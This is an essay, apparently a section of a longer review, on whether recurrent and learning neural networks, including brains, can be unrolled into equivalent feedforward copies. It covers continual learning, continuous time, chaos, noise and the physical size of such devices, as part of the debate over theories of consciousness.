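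A recurrent network with fixed weights can match a plastic one without any such limit. The unit that sends its value back to itself can replace the learner's weight for as long as both networks run. This counts against another claim that Closer to Truth reports, that any system that tracks a plastic network indefinitely must have equivalent plasticity. One could reply that a stored value that scales other signals is itself a weight. But then plasticity no longer means a change in connection strengths, and LSTMs with frozen weights count as plastic.

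Like the binary counter, the replacement needs no loops between different units. The storing unit uses x, the target and its own value, and the output unit takes input from the storing unit without affecting it. Under the 2014 version of integrated information theory, this learner is unconscious for the same reason as the counter, and it can keep learning forever.

Larger learning networks can also take this form if their activities and weights have finitely many possible values, because they are then finite-state machines and the Krohn-Rhodes theorem applies. The same difficulty arises with cycles whose length isn't a power of two. Albantakis and colleagues grant that a feedforward architecture can implement the behaviour of any discrete recurrent system, and they make no exception for systems that learn.

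Recurrent networks with suitable units and rational weights can compute whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. If the weights can also switch between two values at each step, the networks can compute more, because the schedule of switches can be any infinite sequence, including one that no program could produce. A learning rule that derives each change from the network's own activity by ordinary arithmetic provides no such schedule, so this result does not show that such learning adds computing power. Over T steps, moreover, the schedule for one weight is a list of T values, which a designer can build into the layers.

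### Exchange with an environment

A learner usually affects what it learns from. A pupil's answer influences the teacher's next question, and someone who turns their head changes what they see. Closer to Truth draws a further objection from this, citing the computer scientists Dina Goldin and Peter Wegner (2008) among others. In the traditional theory of computation, a function takes an input that is complete at the start and returns an output. In an open-ended exchange, nobody can specify the inputs in advance, because they haven't happened yet. A system that takes part in such an exchange is therefore doing something other than computing a function, although it needs no powers beyond those of a computer. If so, an argument about networks with the same input-output function would not apply to such a system.

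The learner's output at each step is a function of everything it has received up to that step, not just its current input. For example, it answers 0 the first time it receives a 1, and 0.5 the second time. To be equivalent up to a horizon, the copy must match the learner's output at every step up to that horizon, for every possible sequence of inputs, so nobody has to know beforehand which sequence will occur.

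Suppose the teacher always sets x to 1 and chooses each target after seeing the learner's answer. The target is 1 if the answer is below 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The learner first answers 0, so the target is 1. It then answers 0.5, and the target is 1 again. Its third answer is 0.75, so the target is 0, and its fourth answer is 0.375.

The unrolled copy receives the same first input as the learner and also answers 0, so the teacher sets the same target. The copy's next layer then receives what the learner received and gives the same answer, and this continues up to the horizon. The same layers handle all eight possible sequences of three targets. If the teacher sometimes tosses a coin, the two exchanges match for each outcome of the toss, so any given exchange has the same probability with either system.

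The unrolled copy has to give each answer before the next input arrives. It can, because each step's output depends only on inputs already received.

Closer to Truth also reports O'Reilly-Shah's view that a precise match is extraordinarily unlikely in practice, because the environment is unpredictable and chaotic systems magnify tiny differences in the starting state. An unpredictable environment doesn't prevent a match if the copy has the right response to every input. Chaos makes a physical brain harder to copy, because nobody can measure its state exactly. But a designer can copy the starting state of a network with discrete states without any error, so there is no initial difference for chaos to magnify.

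The only remaining part of the objection is that an exchange may go on forever. The general limit on unlimited time already covers this, so Goldin and Wegner's distinction adds nothing to it. The same limit applies to a latch that receives a fixed sequence of signals and influences nobody.

### Continual learning as a test for theories

In the journal version of their paper, O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger also claim that plasticity makes theories of consciousness testable again. They use a framework by Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel, which compares what a theory predicts from a system's inner workings with what an experimenter infers from its behaviour. If the two are entirely independent, one can make the theory's predictions wrong by replacing the system with another that behaves identically. If behaviour fully determines the predictions, the theory can never turn out to be wrong.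 O'Reilly-Shah and his co-authors place plasticity between these extremes, since what a system has learned shows in both its connections and its behaviour.

If a system is already known to learn by changing its weights, an improved answer does show that a connection has changed. A learner of this kind that answers 0.5 to an input of 1 has a weight of 0.5. But the unrolled learner gives the same answer with the same connections it had before the lesson. An experimenter who doesn't know which of the two is answering therefore can't infer a changed connection from an improved answer. So a theory can't escape the dilemma by appealing to the link between plasticity and behaviour, unless something else rules out the unrolled learner.

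Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory could count today's large language models as conscious, because lookup tables and other static systems could replace them without changing their behaviour. He says that theories requiring continual learning avoid this problem in humans, but notes that the proofs from plasticity don't fully settle whether recurrence or plasticity protects a system from unfolding. For any one experiment, however, an unrolled learner is a static replacement for a person who learns, so a theory that requires changing connections faces the same dilemma as one that requires loops. If "continual learning" means only that behaviour changes with experience, the unrolled learner has it too, and the theory comes closer to the behaviourism that Hoel rejects as trivial. To distinguish the person from the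 unrolled learner, Hoel needs a reason to reject a replacement that would fail only after the experiment ends.

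## Systems that run in continuous time

Unrolling assumes that the original network updates in steps, but a neuron's voltage changes continuously, and a spike (the brief pulse by which one neuron signals to others) can arrive at any moment. To unroll a brain, a designer first has to choose a step length, and the copy leaves out whatever happens between steps. A critic can therefore object that the copy is at best approximate, whereas under P2 it has the same input-output function as the original.

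Taken literally, the objection is correct. Its importance depends on whether an experimenter could ever detect the errors.

### Discrete moments and continuous experience

Kent and Wittmann (2021), who study how people experience time, give a different version of the objection in *Time consciousness*. They believe that discrete time is at the core of the controversy over unfolding, although few of the published replies discuss it at length. They describe unfolding as rearranging a system only in space. A system with n layers becomes one with n + m layers, and both take an input at one moment and give an output at a later one.

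Kent and Wittmann connect this with a view of perception that Doerig and others defend elsewhere. On that view, people perceive in discrete moments of up to 450 milliseconds, and the brain marks motion with a static label, as it does colour. Kent and Wittmann think that experience flows and that a single experienced moment can last a few seconds. For example, a Beatles listener hears "Hey" before "Jude" but still hears one phrase.

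Kent and Wittmann criticise integrated information theory on the same grounds. Its defenders calculate φ for an instant and have estimated that one experience takes about a hundred milliseconds. Kent and Wittmann suggest replacing this φ with a quantity spread over time. They say one could consider some of the theory falsified if its predictions don't fit experiences that last for seconds.

This is a dispute about what experience is like, and P2 doesn't depend on its outcome. Someone who believes experience flows can still accept that a feedforward network would give the same reports, including the report that the phrase sounded whole. Unfolding also doesn't restrict a network to one input and one output, since a row of delay nodes can hold the last three seconds of input at once. A φ spread over time would also raise the dilemma again if it differed between two systems that gave the same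 reports.

### How large the errors are

The errors are easiest to see in a single leaky neuron, whose voltage V decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Without input, and with time in milliseconds, it follows

dV/dt = −V/20

If V starts at 1, its true value after 20 milliseconds is e⁻¹, or 0.3679. The simplest way to calculate this in steps is Euler's method, which assumes that V keeps changing at its present rate until the next step. With steps of 1 millisecond, each step multiplies V by 0.95, and the result after 20 steps is 0.3585. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds give 0.3670. Using ten times as many steps reduces the error about tenfold, from 0.0094 to 0.0009.

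For this neuron, a designer can avoid the error altogether. The true voltage shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/20), or 0.9512, in each millisecond, so a weight of 0.9512 in place of 0.95 gives exactly the right value at every step (apart from rounding). This also works with an input, as long as the input stays constant within each step:

V(t+1) = 0.9512 V(t) + 0.0488 I

Here I is the voltage at which the input would eventually hold the neuron. Unrolling this rule reproduces a continuous system exactly at each millisecond mark. If spikes arrive between the marks, rounding their arrival times to the nearest millisecond changes their effect on the later voltage by up to 2.5%.

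Most neuron models aren't linear and have no such shortcut. For Euler's method with step length h, the error after a time T is at most

(hM / 2K)(e^(KT) − 1)

M limits how sharply the true path can bend, and K limits how fast two nearby states can move apart. Each step adds an error of at most h²M/2, because the method follows a straight line where the true path curves. It also multiplies the existing error by at most 1 + hK. Combining these two effects over T/h steps gives the bound.

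Halving the step length halves the error bound, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run, so a designer who relied on it would need exponentially many layers. For the leaky neuron with steps of 1 millisecond, the bound is 0.043 after 20 milliseconds and about 550 after 200, although the voltage never exceeds 1. The actual error after 200 milliseconds is about 0.00001. The bound allows for states that move apart, whereas the leak pulls them together. Each step multiplies the existing error by 0.95, so the total can never exceed 0.025. When the effects of old inputs fade in this way, old errors fade too, and the system's copy doesn't need shorter steps for a longer run.

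For the same number of evaluations, a better method reduces the error much more than shorter steps do. The standard Runge-Kutta method evaluates the rate of change four times per step. With steps of 1 millisecond, its error for the leaky neuron after 20 milliseconds is about 0.00000002. Euler's method with steps of a quarter of a millisecond needs the same number of evaluations, but its error is 0.0023.

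An experimenter's instruments also have limited precision, so P2 needs a margin of error. The unfolding argument still works with any margin too small for the instruments to detect. If the output depends continuously on the state, short enough time steps keep the error within any chosen margin up to a given horizon.

Thresholds are an exception. If a neuron's voltage peaks almost exactly at its firing threshold, a tiny error can change whether the copy produces a spike. Shorter steps make such inputs rarer but don't eliminate them.

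### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences really do grow exponentially. If they grow at a rate λ (here a rate per unit of time, unlike the λ in Miller and Hardt's formula), a starting error ε reaches size δ after a time of

ln(δ/ε) / λ

Suppose differences grow by a factor of e every 10 milliseconds, which makes λ 0.1 per millisecond. A starting error of one millionth then reaches one tenth after 115 milliseconds. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely delays this by only 23 milliseconds. To keep the error below one tenth, the copy needs a starting state accurate to about 45 decimal places for one second and 156,000 for one hour.

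The number of digits needed is always finite because it grows in proportion to the horizon, and logic gates can carry as many digits as the designer wants. If the equations are smooth enough, some methods can solve them with an amount of computation that grows only as a power of the number of digits, so the copy's size also grows as a power of the horizon and not exponentially. Chaos therefore makes the copy of a mathematically described network larger without ruling it out. In a living brain, the random motion of molecules changes a neuron's voltage at decimal places far earlier than the 45th.

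Some evidence suggests that small differences grow quickly in the cortex. Michael London and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the whisker area of rat cortex and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to, each of which can cause more. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a detailed simulation of rat cortex, the random release of transmitter at synapses made the network's activity diverge rapidly and chaotically.

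Such small differences can also affect behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* describes experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex evoked a whisker movement. Stimulating a single neuron in the whisker area of the sensory cortex had a weak but statistically significant effect on behaviour. A defender of the unfolding argument therefore can't assume that wrong spikes average out before they affect behaviour.

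### Matching a noisy brain's probabilities

The best reply is that a noisy brain's neurons don't fire in exactly the same way either when someone sees the same picture twice. An experimenter can't compare the copy's spikes with those the brain would have produced in its place, but can compare how often each response occurs over many trials. The copy therefore has to match the brain's probabilities, and it needs its own random units to do so, like those in the construction by He and colleagues.

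This greatly reduces the precision the copy needs. If, from any given state, the copy's probability for any set of next states differs from the brain's by at most η, then after n steps the probability of any sequence of events differs by at most nη. To see why, suppose the brain and the copy run side by side, using the same random numbers in a way that makes them agree as often as possible. While they are in the same state, the chance that they separate at the next step is at most η, so the chance that they separate within n steps is at most nη. The error therefore grows at most linearly with the number of steps, even if the system would be chaotic without its noise.

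For a rough estimate, suppose independent, normally distributed noise disturbs each of 86 billion units every millisecond, and the copy calculates each unit's next value with an error of r times the size of the noise. Then η is at most about 0.4 × r × √(86 billion), or 117,000 r. The table compares the precision needed to keep nη below 1% with the precision needed to copy the noiseless chaotic system.

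| Horizon | Decimal places to follow a chaotic system without noise | Decimal places below the noise to match probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 45 | 11 |
| 1 hour | 156,000 | 14 |
| 80 years | 110 billion | 20 |

The last column assumes that noise reaches every part of the brain's state. If the noise missed some part, the copy would have to follow that part more precisely. But the calculation shows that chaos and noise together are a much weaker objection than chaos alone.

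Under this reply, the copy must still get timing right, because some responses in the cortex are very reliable. According to *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, more than 70% of the recorded neurons' spikes during a touch task were tied to the moment of touch, and the number of spikes after a touch varied almost as little as is theoretically possible. *Encoding performance of cortical neurons* reports that only a few hundred neurons can reliably reflect a single incoming spike with millisecond precision. A copy that matched only average firing rates would not reproduce these responses.

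Nolte and colleagues found that even weak input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, could briefly overcome the chaos in their simulation and make spike times reliable. An input that brings different starting states to the same response can also make copying easier, because it removes some of the copy's earlier errors.

### Copies that don't use steps

A feedforward copy can run continuously instead of in steps. A delay line, such as a long cable, delivers a signal unchanged some time later. At every instant, connections at several points along the cable provide the input as it was 1 millisecond ago, 2 milliseconds ago and so on. A static feedforward network, whose output depends only on the signals it currently receives, can then compute the response continuously.

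For the leaky neuron, this network only has to add up the signals, with weights that are multiplied by 0.9512 for each millisecond of delay. After 80 milliseconds, an input retains e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of its original effect, so a cable with an 80-millisecond delay captures most of the effect of past inputs. The match is approximate because the cable has a limited number of connections and drops older inputs.

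In principle, a cable long enough to hold the entire input since the start would allow an exact match up to the horizon, but the rest of the device would have to compute the right output for every possible signal in the cable. This mapping is the continuous equivalent of a lookup table, and a network with finitely many units can generally only approximate it.

Leaky filters can replace the cable. Boyd and Chua's theorem on fading memory also has a version for continuous time, in which a finite set of linear filters feeds the static network. In a chain of leaky filters, each one delays and blurs the signal further. If each has a time constant of 5 milliseconds, the fifth filter's response to a brief pulse peaks after 20 milliseconds.

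But each leaky filter has its own memory, so a critic may deny that a chain of them is feedforward, as with the binary counter. A delay line avoids this problem because the signal only passes through it.

### Feedforward copies of single neurons

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how well feedforward networks can copy neurons that run in continuous time. They simulated neurons and trained the networks to predict their voltage and spikes in each millisecond from the inputs in a preceding window.

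They started with a leaky neuron that had 100 synapses and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A network with one hidden unit and a window of 80 milliseconds predicted its spikes with an AUC of 0.997. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so guessing would give 0.5. The hidden unit's learned weights faded exponentially with the age of the input, as they should for a leaky neuron.

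The harder test used a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex, with 639 compartments and 12 types of ion channel. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units and a window of 43 milliseconds reached an AUC of 0.977. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each reached 0.991 and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

Most of the difficulty came from the cell's NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the local voltage as well as the transmitter, and whose effect fades slowly. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to reach an AUC of 0.991. Adding layers and lengthening the window to 120 milliseconds raised the AUC to 0.996.

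The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers for the full model. It also reports that the network did well on inputs far outside its training data, which matters for input-output equivalence. *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 24 neuron models, providing three-layer feedforward networks for them and using the remaining error to measure each neuron's complexity.

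An AUC of 0.991 still leaves the network well short of equivalence with the simulated cell. The cell fired about once per second, so a typical second contained one millisecond with a spike and 999 without. To turn the network's scores into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which gives about two false spikes per second, twice the number of real ones. Some of these were probably near misses, because a spike predicted one millisecond too early or late counts as false. But if one extra spike causes 28 others, a network built from such copies could soon behave differently from the original.

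The test also compared the networks with a simulation that itself runs in small steps, not with a living cell. It covered only single neurons. Replacing every neuron in a brain with a feedforward network would leave the loops between neurons in place, and the designer would still have to unroll them.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, later matched the same cell model with much smaller recurrent networks. Their ELM model has a set of leaky memory units, each with its own time constant, and a small network that updates them from the inputs and their current values. A second version, the Branch-ELM, first sums neighbouring inputs on each branch of the cell. The table shows roughly how many trainable parameters each model needed for an AUC of 0.991.

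| Model | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | Feedforward | 10 million |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 266,000 |
| ELM | Recurrent | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM | Recurrent | 8,000 |

Spieler and colleagues conclude that recurrent computation is well suited to modelling cortical neurons. Their results support this, although recurrence doesn't explain the whole difference between the recurrent and feedforward networks. The Branch-ELM also uses information about which synapses are neighbours, and it did worse when they scrambled this information. The LSTM didn't use this information and still needed only about 1/38 as many parameters as the feedforward network.

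Removing the loops doesn't require 10 million parameters, however. That is the size of one feedforward network that training happened to find, and Beniaguev and colleagues point out that much smaller ones may exist. Unrolling the Branch-ELM over 150 steps of one millisecond gives a feedforward network with 150 copies of its 8,000 parameters, or 1.2 million in total. This network matches the Branch-ELM exactly for the first 150 milliseconds. After that, a sliding window of the same length may still do well, because Spieler and colleagues found that time constants of around 25 milliseconds were the most useful.

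### Whether integrated information theory can use the objection

Integrated information theory has its own problem with continuous time. Albantakis and colleagues calculate φ from a table of probabilities, for which they assume that the system updates in discrete steps and has a finite number of possible states.

Barrett and Mediano (2019) point out in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that most physical systems don't fit these assumptions. The calculation treats all of a system's states as equally likely beforehand. But a neuron's voltage has no precise upper or lower limit, so the probability can't be spread evenly over all its values.

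Another difficulty is that dividing the voltage into a few levels can discard information needed to predict the next state. Suppose one records only whether the leaky neuron's voltage is above 0.5. In one millisecond without input, a voltage of 0.90 falls to 0.86, which is still above 0.5, while a voltage of 0.51 falls to 0.49, which is below it. Both voltages start in the same recorded state but end in different ones. Predicting the next state therefore requires knowledge of earlier inputs, which the formula for φ does not include.

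The theory's rule is to use the step length and set of levels that together give the highest φ. Barrett and Mediano note that nobody can carry out this search for a real physical system. They also argue that the maximum is undefined if, under even one possible description, the next state depends on more than the present one. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, conclude that the calculation gives no result for brains.

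This makes the objection from continuous time awkward for the theory's defenders. If they say that unrolling doesn't apply to the brain because the brain isn't discrete, then φ as they define it doesn't apply either, and the brain has no φ value to compare with a feedforward network's zero. If they describe the brain in discrete steps to calculate φ, a designer can unroll the system they describe. Steps of 100 milliseconds would be too coarse to reproduce all of a person's behaviour, but the designer can use shorter steps than the theory does.

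The defenders could also argue that the brain is discrete at the smallest scale. Sanfey (2024), in *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*, reports that the theory's creators accept Barrett's criticism but consider it an open question whether reality is continuous or granular at the Planck scale, around 10⁻⁴³ seconds. If it is granular and a brain has finitely many states, exact unrolling is mathematically possible but would take about 10⁴⁰ layers per millisecond.

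Barrett and colleagues favour rewriting the theory for continuous fields, in particular the electromagnetic field produced by brain activity. Defenders of such a theory could object to discrete steps without undermining their own measure. But they would have to work out again which systems are unconscious, because the proof that φ is zero in feedforward networks uses the discrete definition. They would also face the same dilemma if the new measure still differed greatly between a brain and a copy that no experiment could distinguish from it.

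Recurrent processing theory doesn't have this problem, because signals can return to earlier areas in continuous time as well as in discrete steps. Its defenders can raise the objection without contradicting their own theory, but it does little to help them against a copy whose errors are too small to detect among the brain's own noise.

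## What an unfolded network would be like as a physical device

Suppose a designer builds a physical, unrolled copy of a person's brain, with one layer for each millisecond. The first layer receives the brain's starting state and one millisecond of signals from the eyes, ears and body. It computes the next state, passes it to the second layer and sends the muscles their signals for that millisecond. It then does no more computing. Each later layer does the same with the next millisecond of input, so activity moves through the device at a thousand layers per second.

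If the copy starts at birth and has an 80-year horizon, the layer for the first millisecond of the person's fiftieth birthday is idle for fifty years, works for a millisecond and never works again. When the wave of activity reaches the last layer, the device stops, whatever the person would have been doing at that moment.

### Single-use layers and sliding windows

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a very small circuit of this kind. The original has two one-bit memories, x and y, and an input u:

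x(t+1) = y(t)
y(t+1) = x(t) XOR u(t)

The output is x. In the recurrent version, one memory cell holds y the whole time. The unfolded version has a separate node for y at each step, and each node takes a value only once. To read the current value of y in the unfolded version, an experimenter has to know which step the device has reached.

The same goes for anything that reads a stored value. Doerig and colleagues sketch a one-way network for global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness involves making information available to many processes in the brain. A chain of layers keeps the information active by copying it from each layer to the next, and other processes can read it at any layer. A physical device would need a separate copy of each of those processes at every layer where the process might be needed.

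Once a run is over, someone could load a new starting state and use the device again. Connecting the last layer to the first would do this automatically, and the device could run without stopping. But it would then contain a loop and no longer be feedforward, because signals would return to layers that had already been used. Two layers passing the state back and forth would then work as well as a trillion layers.

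A network with a sliding window avoids the stop in a different way and can run for as long as its parts last. Such a window is enough if the original network's memory fades. All the layers work at every step. With a window of 300 milliseconds, the device runs 300 overlapping calculations, each started from zero at a different moment, and only the one that has run longest determines the output.

### Setting the starting state

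Safron objects that researchers have demonstrated the equivalence only for systems that start from the same initial conditions and then develop under identical circumstances. This is true, but two identical recurrent networks would also behave differently if they started in different states or received different inputs. The starting state is an input to the unfolded network's first layer, as y(0) was for the chain of gates that replaced the latch, so one device can match the original from any starting state.

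Supplying that state is still very hard. For a brain already in use, somebody would have to read the activity of 86 billion neurons within about a millisecond, before it changed, and write it into the first layer. If the copy is to learn, the state also includes the strengths of the connections.

A sliding-window network doesn't need such a reading, but it does need a warm-up because its window is partly empty at first. A surgeon fitting an implant with a 300-millisecond window could connect the incoming nerve fibres first and the outgoing ones 300 milliseconds later, when the window would be full.

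### Volume, power and signal delay

A human brain takes up about 1.2 litres and uses about 20 watts. The totals below assume that each copy in the unrolled device needs the same volume and power.

| Horizon | Copies | Volume | Edge of a cube that size | Time for light to cross it | Power if every copy runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 300 | 0.36 m³ | 0.7 m | 2.4 nanoseconds | 6 kilowatts |
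| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 4,320 m³ | 16 m | 54 nanoseconds | 72 megawatts |
| 80 years | 2.5 trillion | 3 km³ | 1.4 km | 4.8 microseconds | 5 × 10¹³ watts |

The device for an hour is the size of a small apartment block. The one for a lifetime has more than a thousand times the volume of the Great Pyramid, but would still fit in a valley. Signals travelling at close to the speed of light could get from its one pair of eyes to any layer within about 5 microseconds, or half a percent of a step. At 100 metres per second, the speed of a fast nerve fibre, they would take about 14 seconds.

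The lifetime device's power use depends on whether its idle layers draw power. If only the active layer does, the device runs on 20 watts, like the brain. If all the layers do, it needs roughly two and a half times as much power as humanity now uses.

The sound-processing implant in Doerig and colleagues' example is much smaller. At the brain's average density, its 30 billion units would take up about 0.4 litres and use 7 watts. But the 100 million neurons it replaces take up only 1.4 millilitres at that density, so the implant would need much smaller units to fit in the same space.

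### What the arithmetic leaves out

These totals include the wiring inside each copy but not the cables that bring input to the copies. A single cable running past 2.5 trillion copies in order, each about 10 centimetres wide, would be about 270 million kilometres long, and a signal would take 15 minutes to reach the far end. A cable that repeatedly split in two would reach every copy after 42 splits and avoid this delay, but its branches would take up space.

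Heat is negligible if only one layer works at a time. A layer releases 0.02 joules in the one millisecond it runs, enough to warm 1.2 litres of water by four millionths of a degree. But if all the layers of the lifetime device ran at once and the cube could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would have to be about 2,900 kelvin, well above the melting point of steel.

The 20-watt figure therefore depends on idle layers drawing almost no power. Even 8 trillionths of a watt per idle layer would add another 20 watts in total. Each layer would have to keep its fixed weights without power for up to 80 years, then switch on when the wave arrived.

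Faults are probably a harder problem. Every layer has to work, so for a 99% chance of completing 80 years, each layer's chance of failing badly enough to ruin the run must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Building each layer in triplicate and taking a majority vote raises this limit to about one in 27 million for each copy, provided that the faults are independent and the voting circuits work. With three copies of every layer, the device takes up 9 cubic kilometres.

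### Matching the original's timing

Kent and Wittmann write that a recurrent system and its unfolded counterpart produce their outputs at the same times but get from input to output in different ways. In a physical device, the timing matches only if each layer takes exactly as long as one step of the recurrent system.

Suppose each layer takes 1.01 milliseconds. A response that takes the person 300 milliseconds then takes the copy 303. This lag doesn't grow from one response to the next, because each layer receives whatever input is arriving when the wave reaches it. But it does grow while the copy keeps time without outside cues. If the copy were asked to press a button after counting out an hour, it would press it 36 seconds late. A shared clock that triggers each layer would prevent this.

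A wide, shallow network that handles 1,000 inputs in ten layers passes even the last input through all ten. If each layer takes one millisecond, the network's answer comes nine milliseconds later than an unrolled network's. Its layers would have to be ten times as fast to match it.

Logic gates that switch in 10 picoseconds can pass a signal through 100 million gates in a row within a millisecond, but neurons have no such speed to spare. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that units in computer-vision networks turn their input into output instantly, while biological neurons approach their final response gradually, even when they form no loops with one another. In a simulation, each neuron's next state therefore depends on its present one. A leaky neuron keeps most of its voltage from one millisecond to the next, so a layer of such neurons can't finish its work in a single step. Building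 the unfolded copy from living neurons would also bring back the stored values that a strictly feedforward network excludes.

### Injury

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that a recurrent network running for a finite time and its unrolled version compute exactly the same thing, but that their implementations differ in clear and important ways. Physical damage exposes those differences because each location in the unrolled device corresponds to a particular time step in the recurrent network's operation.

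Destroying part of a brain removes it from then on, but a cut at one place in the device removes the corresponding part for only a millisecond. The cut changes nothing if the wave of activity has already passed. Otherwise it has no effect until the wave arrives, which may be decades later. If the cut destroys a whole layer, the run ends there, even though all the later layers are intact.

Kanai and Ma's circuit is a small example of the mismatch. Suppose both memories start at 0, and the input is 1 at step 0 and 0 afterward. The output then switches on at every second step. Now suppose a fault at step 3 leaves y stuck at 1.

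| Device | Output at steps 0 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Either version, undamaged | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Recurrent, y stuck at 1 from step 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Unfolded, only the step-3 node for y stuck at 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Unfolded, every node for y stuck at 1 from step 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

At step 3, y would have been 1 anyway, so the single stuck node in the unfolded circuit does no harm. The recurrent circuit goes wrong because the same memory cell is still stuck at step 4, when y should be 0. As with the latch's severed loop, an experimenter has to repeat the damage at every later step to get the same behaviour from the unfolded circuit. For a brain injury 40 years before the horizon, that means repeating the injury in 1.3 trillion copies.

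Safron is therefore right that unrolled systems tend to diverge from their recurrent counterparts when someone intervenes on them, and Usher is right to doubt that the two react alike to structural perturbations. Kanai and Ma conclude that unfolding preserves a system's behaviour at its boundary but not its responses to internal interventions, because interventions on the two versions don't correspond one to one. They leave open whether a part that persists through time, like the memory cell for y, matters for consciousness.

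### Stimulation as an input

Doerig and colleagues' reply to such cases is to count electrodes and magnetic pulses as inputs. For a brief pulse this works without difficulty. If z(t) is the stimulation at step t and S records how strongly it reaches each unit, the rule for the original becomes

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + S z(t))

Each layer of the copy applies the same rule, so a pulse at step t affects only the layer that is active at step t. A magnetic coil held against the device's surface would mostly affect idle layers, so the device needs a sensor to measure the coil's field and send the reading to the active layer.

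Replacing a network's whole state at one moment is just as easy to reproduce in an unrolled copy. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* describes such an experiment on an artificial network that identifies the front object in an image at its first step and the partly hidden one behind it at its second. After the first step, the researchers replaced the network's internal state with that of an identical network that had been given a different front object. The network became significantly worse at identifying the hidden object, while its answers about the front object hardly changed. In an unrolled copy, replacing the signals passing from the first layer to the second would produce the same errors.

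Lasting interventions need more preparation. The designer can add a signal for each unit that is 1 while the unit is healthy and 0 once a lesion has destroyed it. Each layer multiplies its units' activity by these signals and passes the signals to the next layer, so a lesion that arrives as an input at one step disables the same units in every later layer. This takes 86 billion extra signals per layer, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ if lesions can also cut single connections. Drugs can be handled similarly, by supplying the concentration as an input to every layer while the drug lasts, which would be 3.6 million layers for an hour of anaesthesia.

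Usher and colleagues propose briefly disrupting recurrent processing in volunteers with magnetic stimulation, drugs or optogenetics (which uses light to control genetically modified neurons), then asking them whether their experience changed. A copy with the right inputs would give the same answers. The separate dispute over evidence includes whether researchers may combine such answers with knowledge of the human brain.

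The reply thus covers any intervention that the designer has provided for in advance and can describe as a change to the original's units, connections or chemistry. It doesn't cover a cut made in the device itself, which has no counterpart in the brain, or an effect that the designer's description omits, such as swelling. These cases don't refute P2 if it is about responses to a stated list of interventions, but P2 is false if it means that the two physical objects react alike to the same injury.

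An experimenter who can open the device can tell which system it is by recording from its units, without cutting anything. For their four-unit recurrent network and the chain that imitates it, He and colleagues calculate that recording one interior unit with a sensor that errs 10% of the time takes about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the right system. Recording all four units takes about four trials. P3 sets such measurements aside, but the same electrode can both stimulate and record, so Doerig and colleagues have to separate interventions that the copy must reproduce from those that only reveal how it works.

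### Repair

Safron adds that unrolled systems can't repair their structure. This is wrong if it refers to the recovery that the copy is supposed to imitate. After a stroke, a patient may regain speech as the surviving connections change. If the copy receives the stroke as an input and represents the changing connection strengths in its activity, it loses and regains speech on the same schedule as the patient.

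The claim is more accurate about damage to the device's own parts. A layer can't report a fault to an earlier layer, because the report would have to travel backwards. But a layer that has finished its work doesn't need repair, and a majority vote among spare copies can hide a fault in a layer that is still waiting, without any report. Technicians could also repair the waiting layers from outside, usually years before those layers are needed.

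## Whether the argument needs a network that could be built

Nobody is likely to build three cubic kilometres of artificial neurons to copy one person. Doerig and colleagues accept that nobody will probably ever see an unfolded cortex, but they don't think this counts against their argument. They call the existence of unfolded systems a mathematical fact and contrast these systems with the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Because there is a recipe for unfolding a network, a critic can't simply insist that unfolded systems are impossible, as they can with zombies.

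But the laws of nature might prevent anyone from ever following the recipe to build the network, and it isn't obvious that a theory about actual brains has to account for a network that could never exist.

### Four kinds of possibility

A feedforward counterpart is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Three stricter standards require, in turn, that the laws of nature allow it, that the observable universe contain enough matter for it, and that engineers be able to build it today. The table applies all four standards to a lookup table for a single on/off input over one second, a brain unrolled for 80 years, and the one-way tollbooth circuit that Hanson and Walker designed.

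| Standard | Lookup table, one second | Brain unrolled for 80 years | One-way tollbooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Laws of nature | Impossible | Apparently possible | Possible |
| Matter available | Impossible | Apparently possible | Possible |
| Present technology | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

Even with enough matter, the speed of light would rule out the lookup table. A signal has to reach the right row within the second, so all 10³⁰¹ rows must lie within one light-second of the input. A solid ball of that radius would contain only about 10⁵⁵ atoms. The unrolled brain avoids this problem because signals can cross it in microseconds. If it also has to carry the changing connection strengths of a brain that learns, it becomes about 5,000 times as large, but it would still fit in a cube 25 kilometres on a side, the size of a small asteroid.

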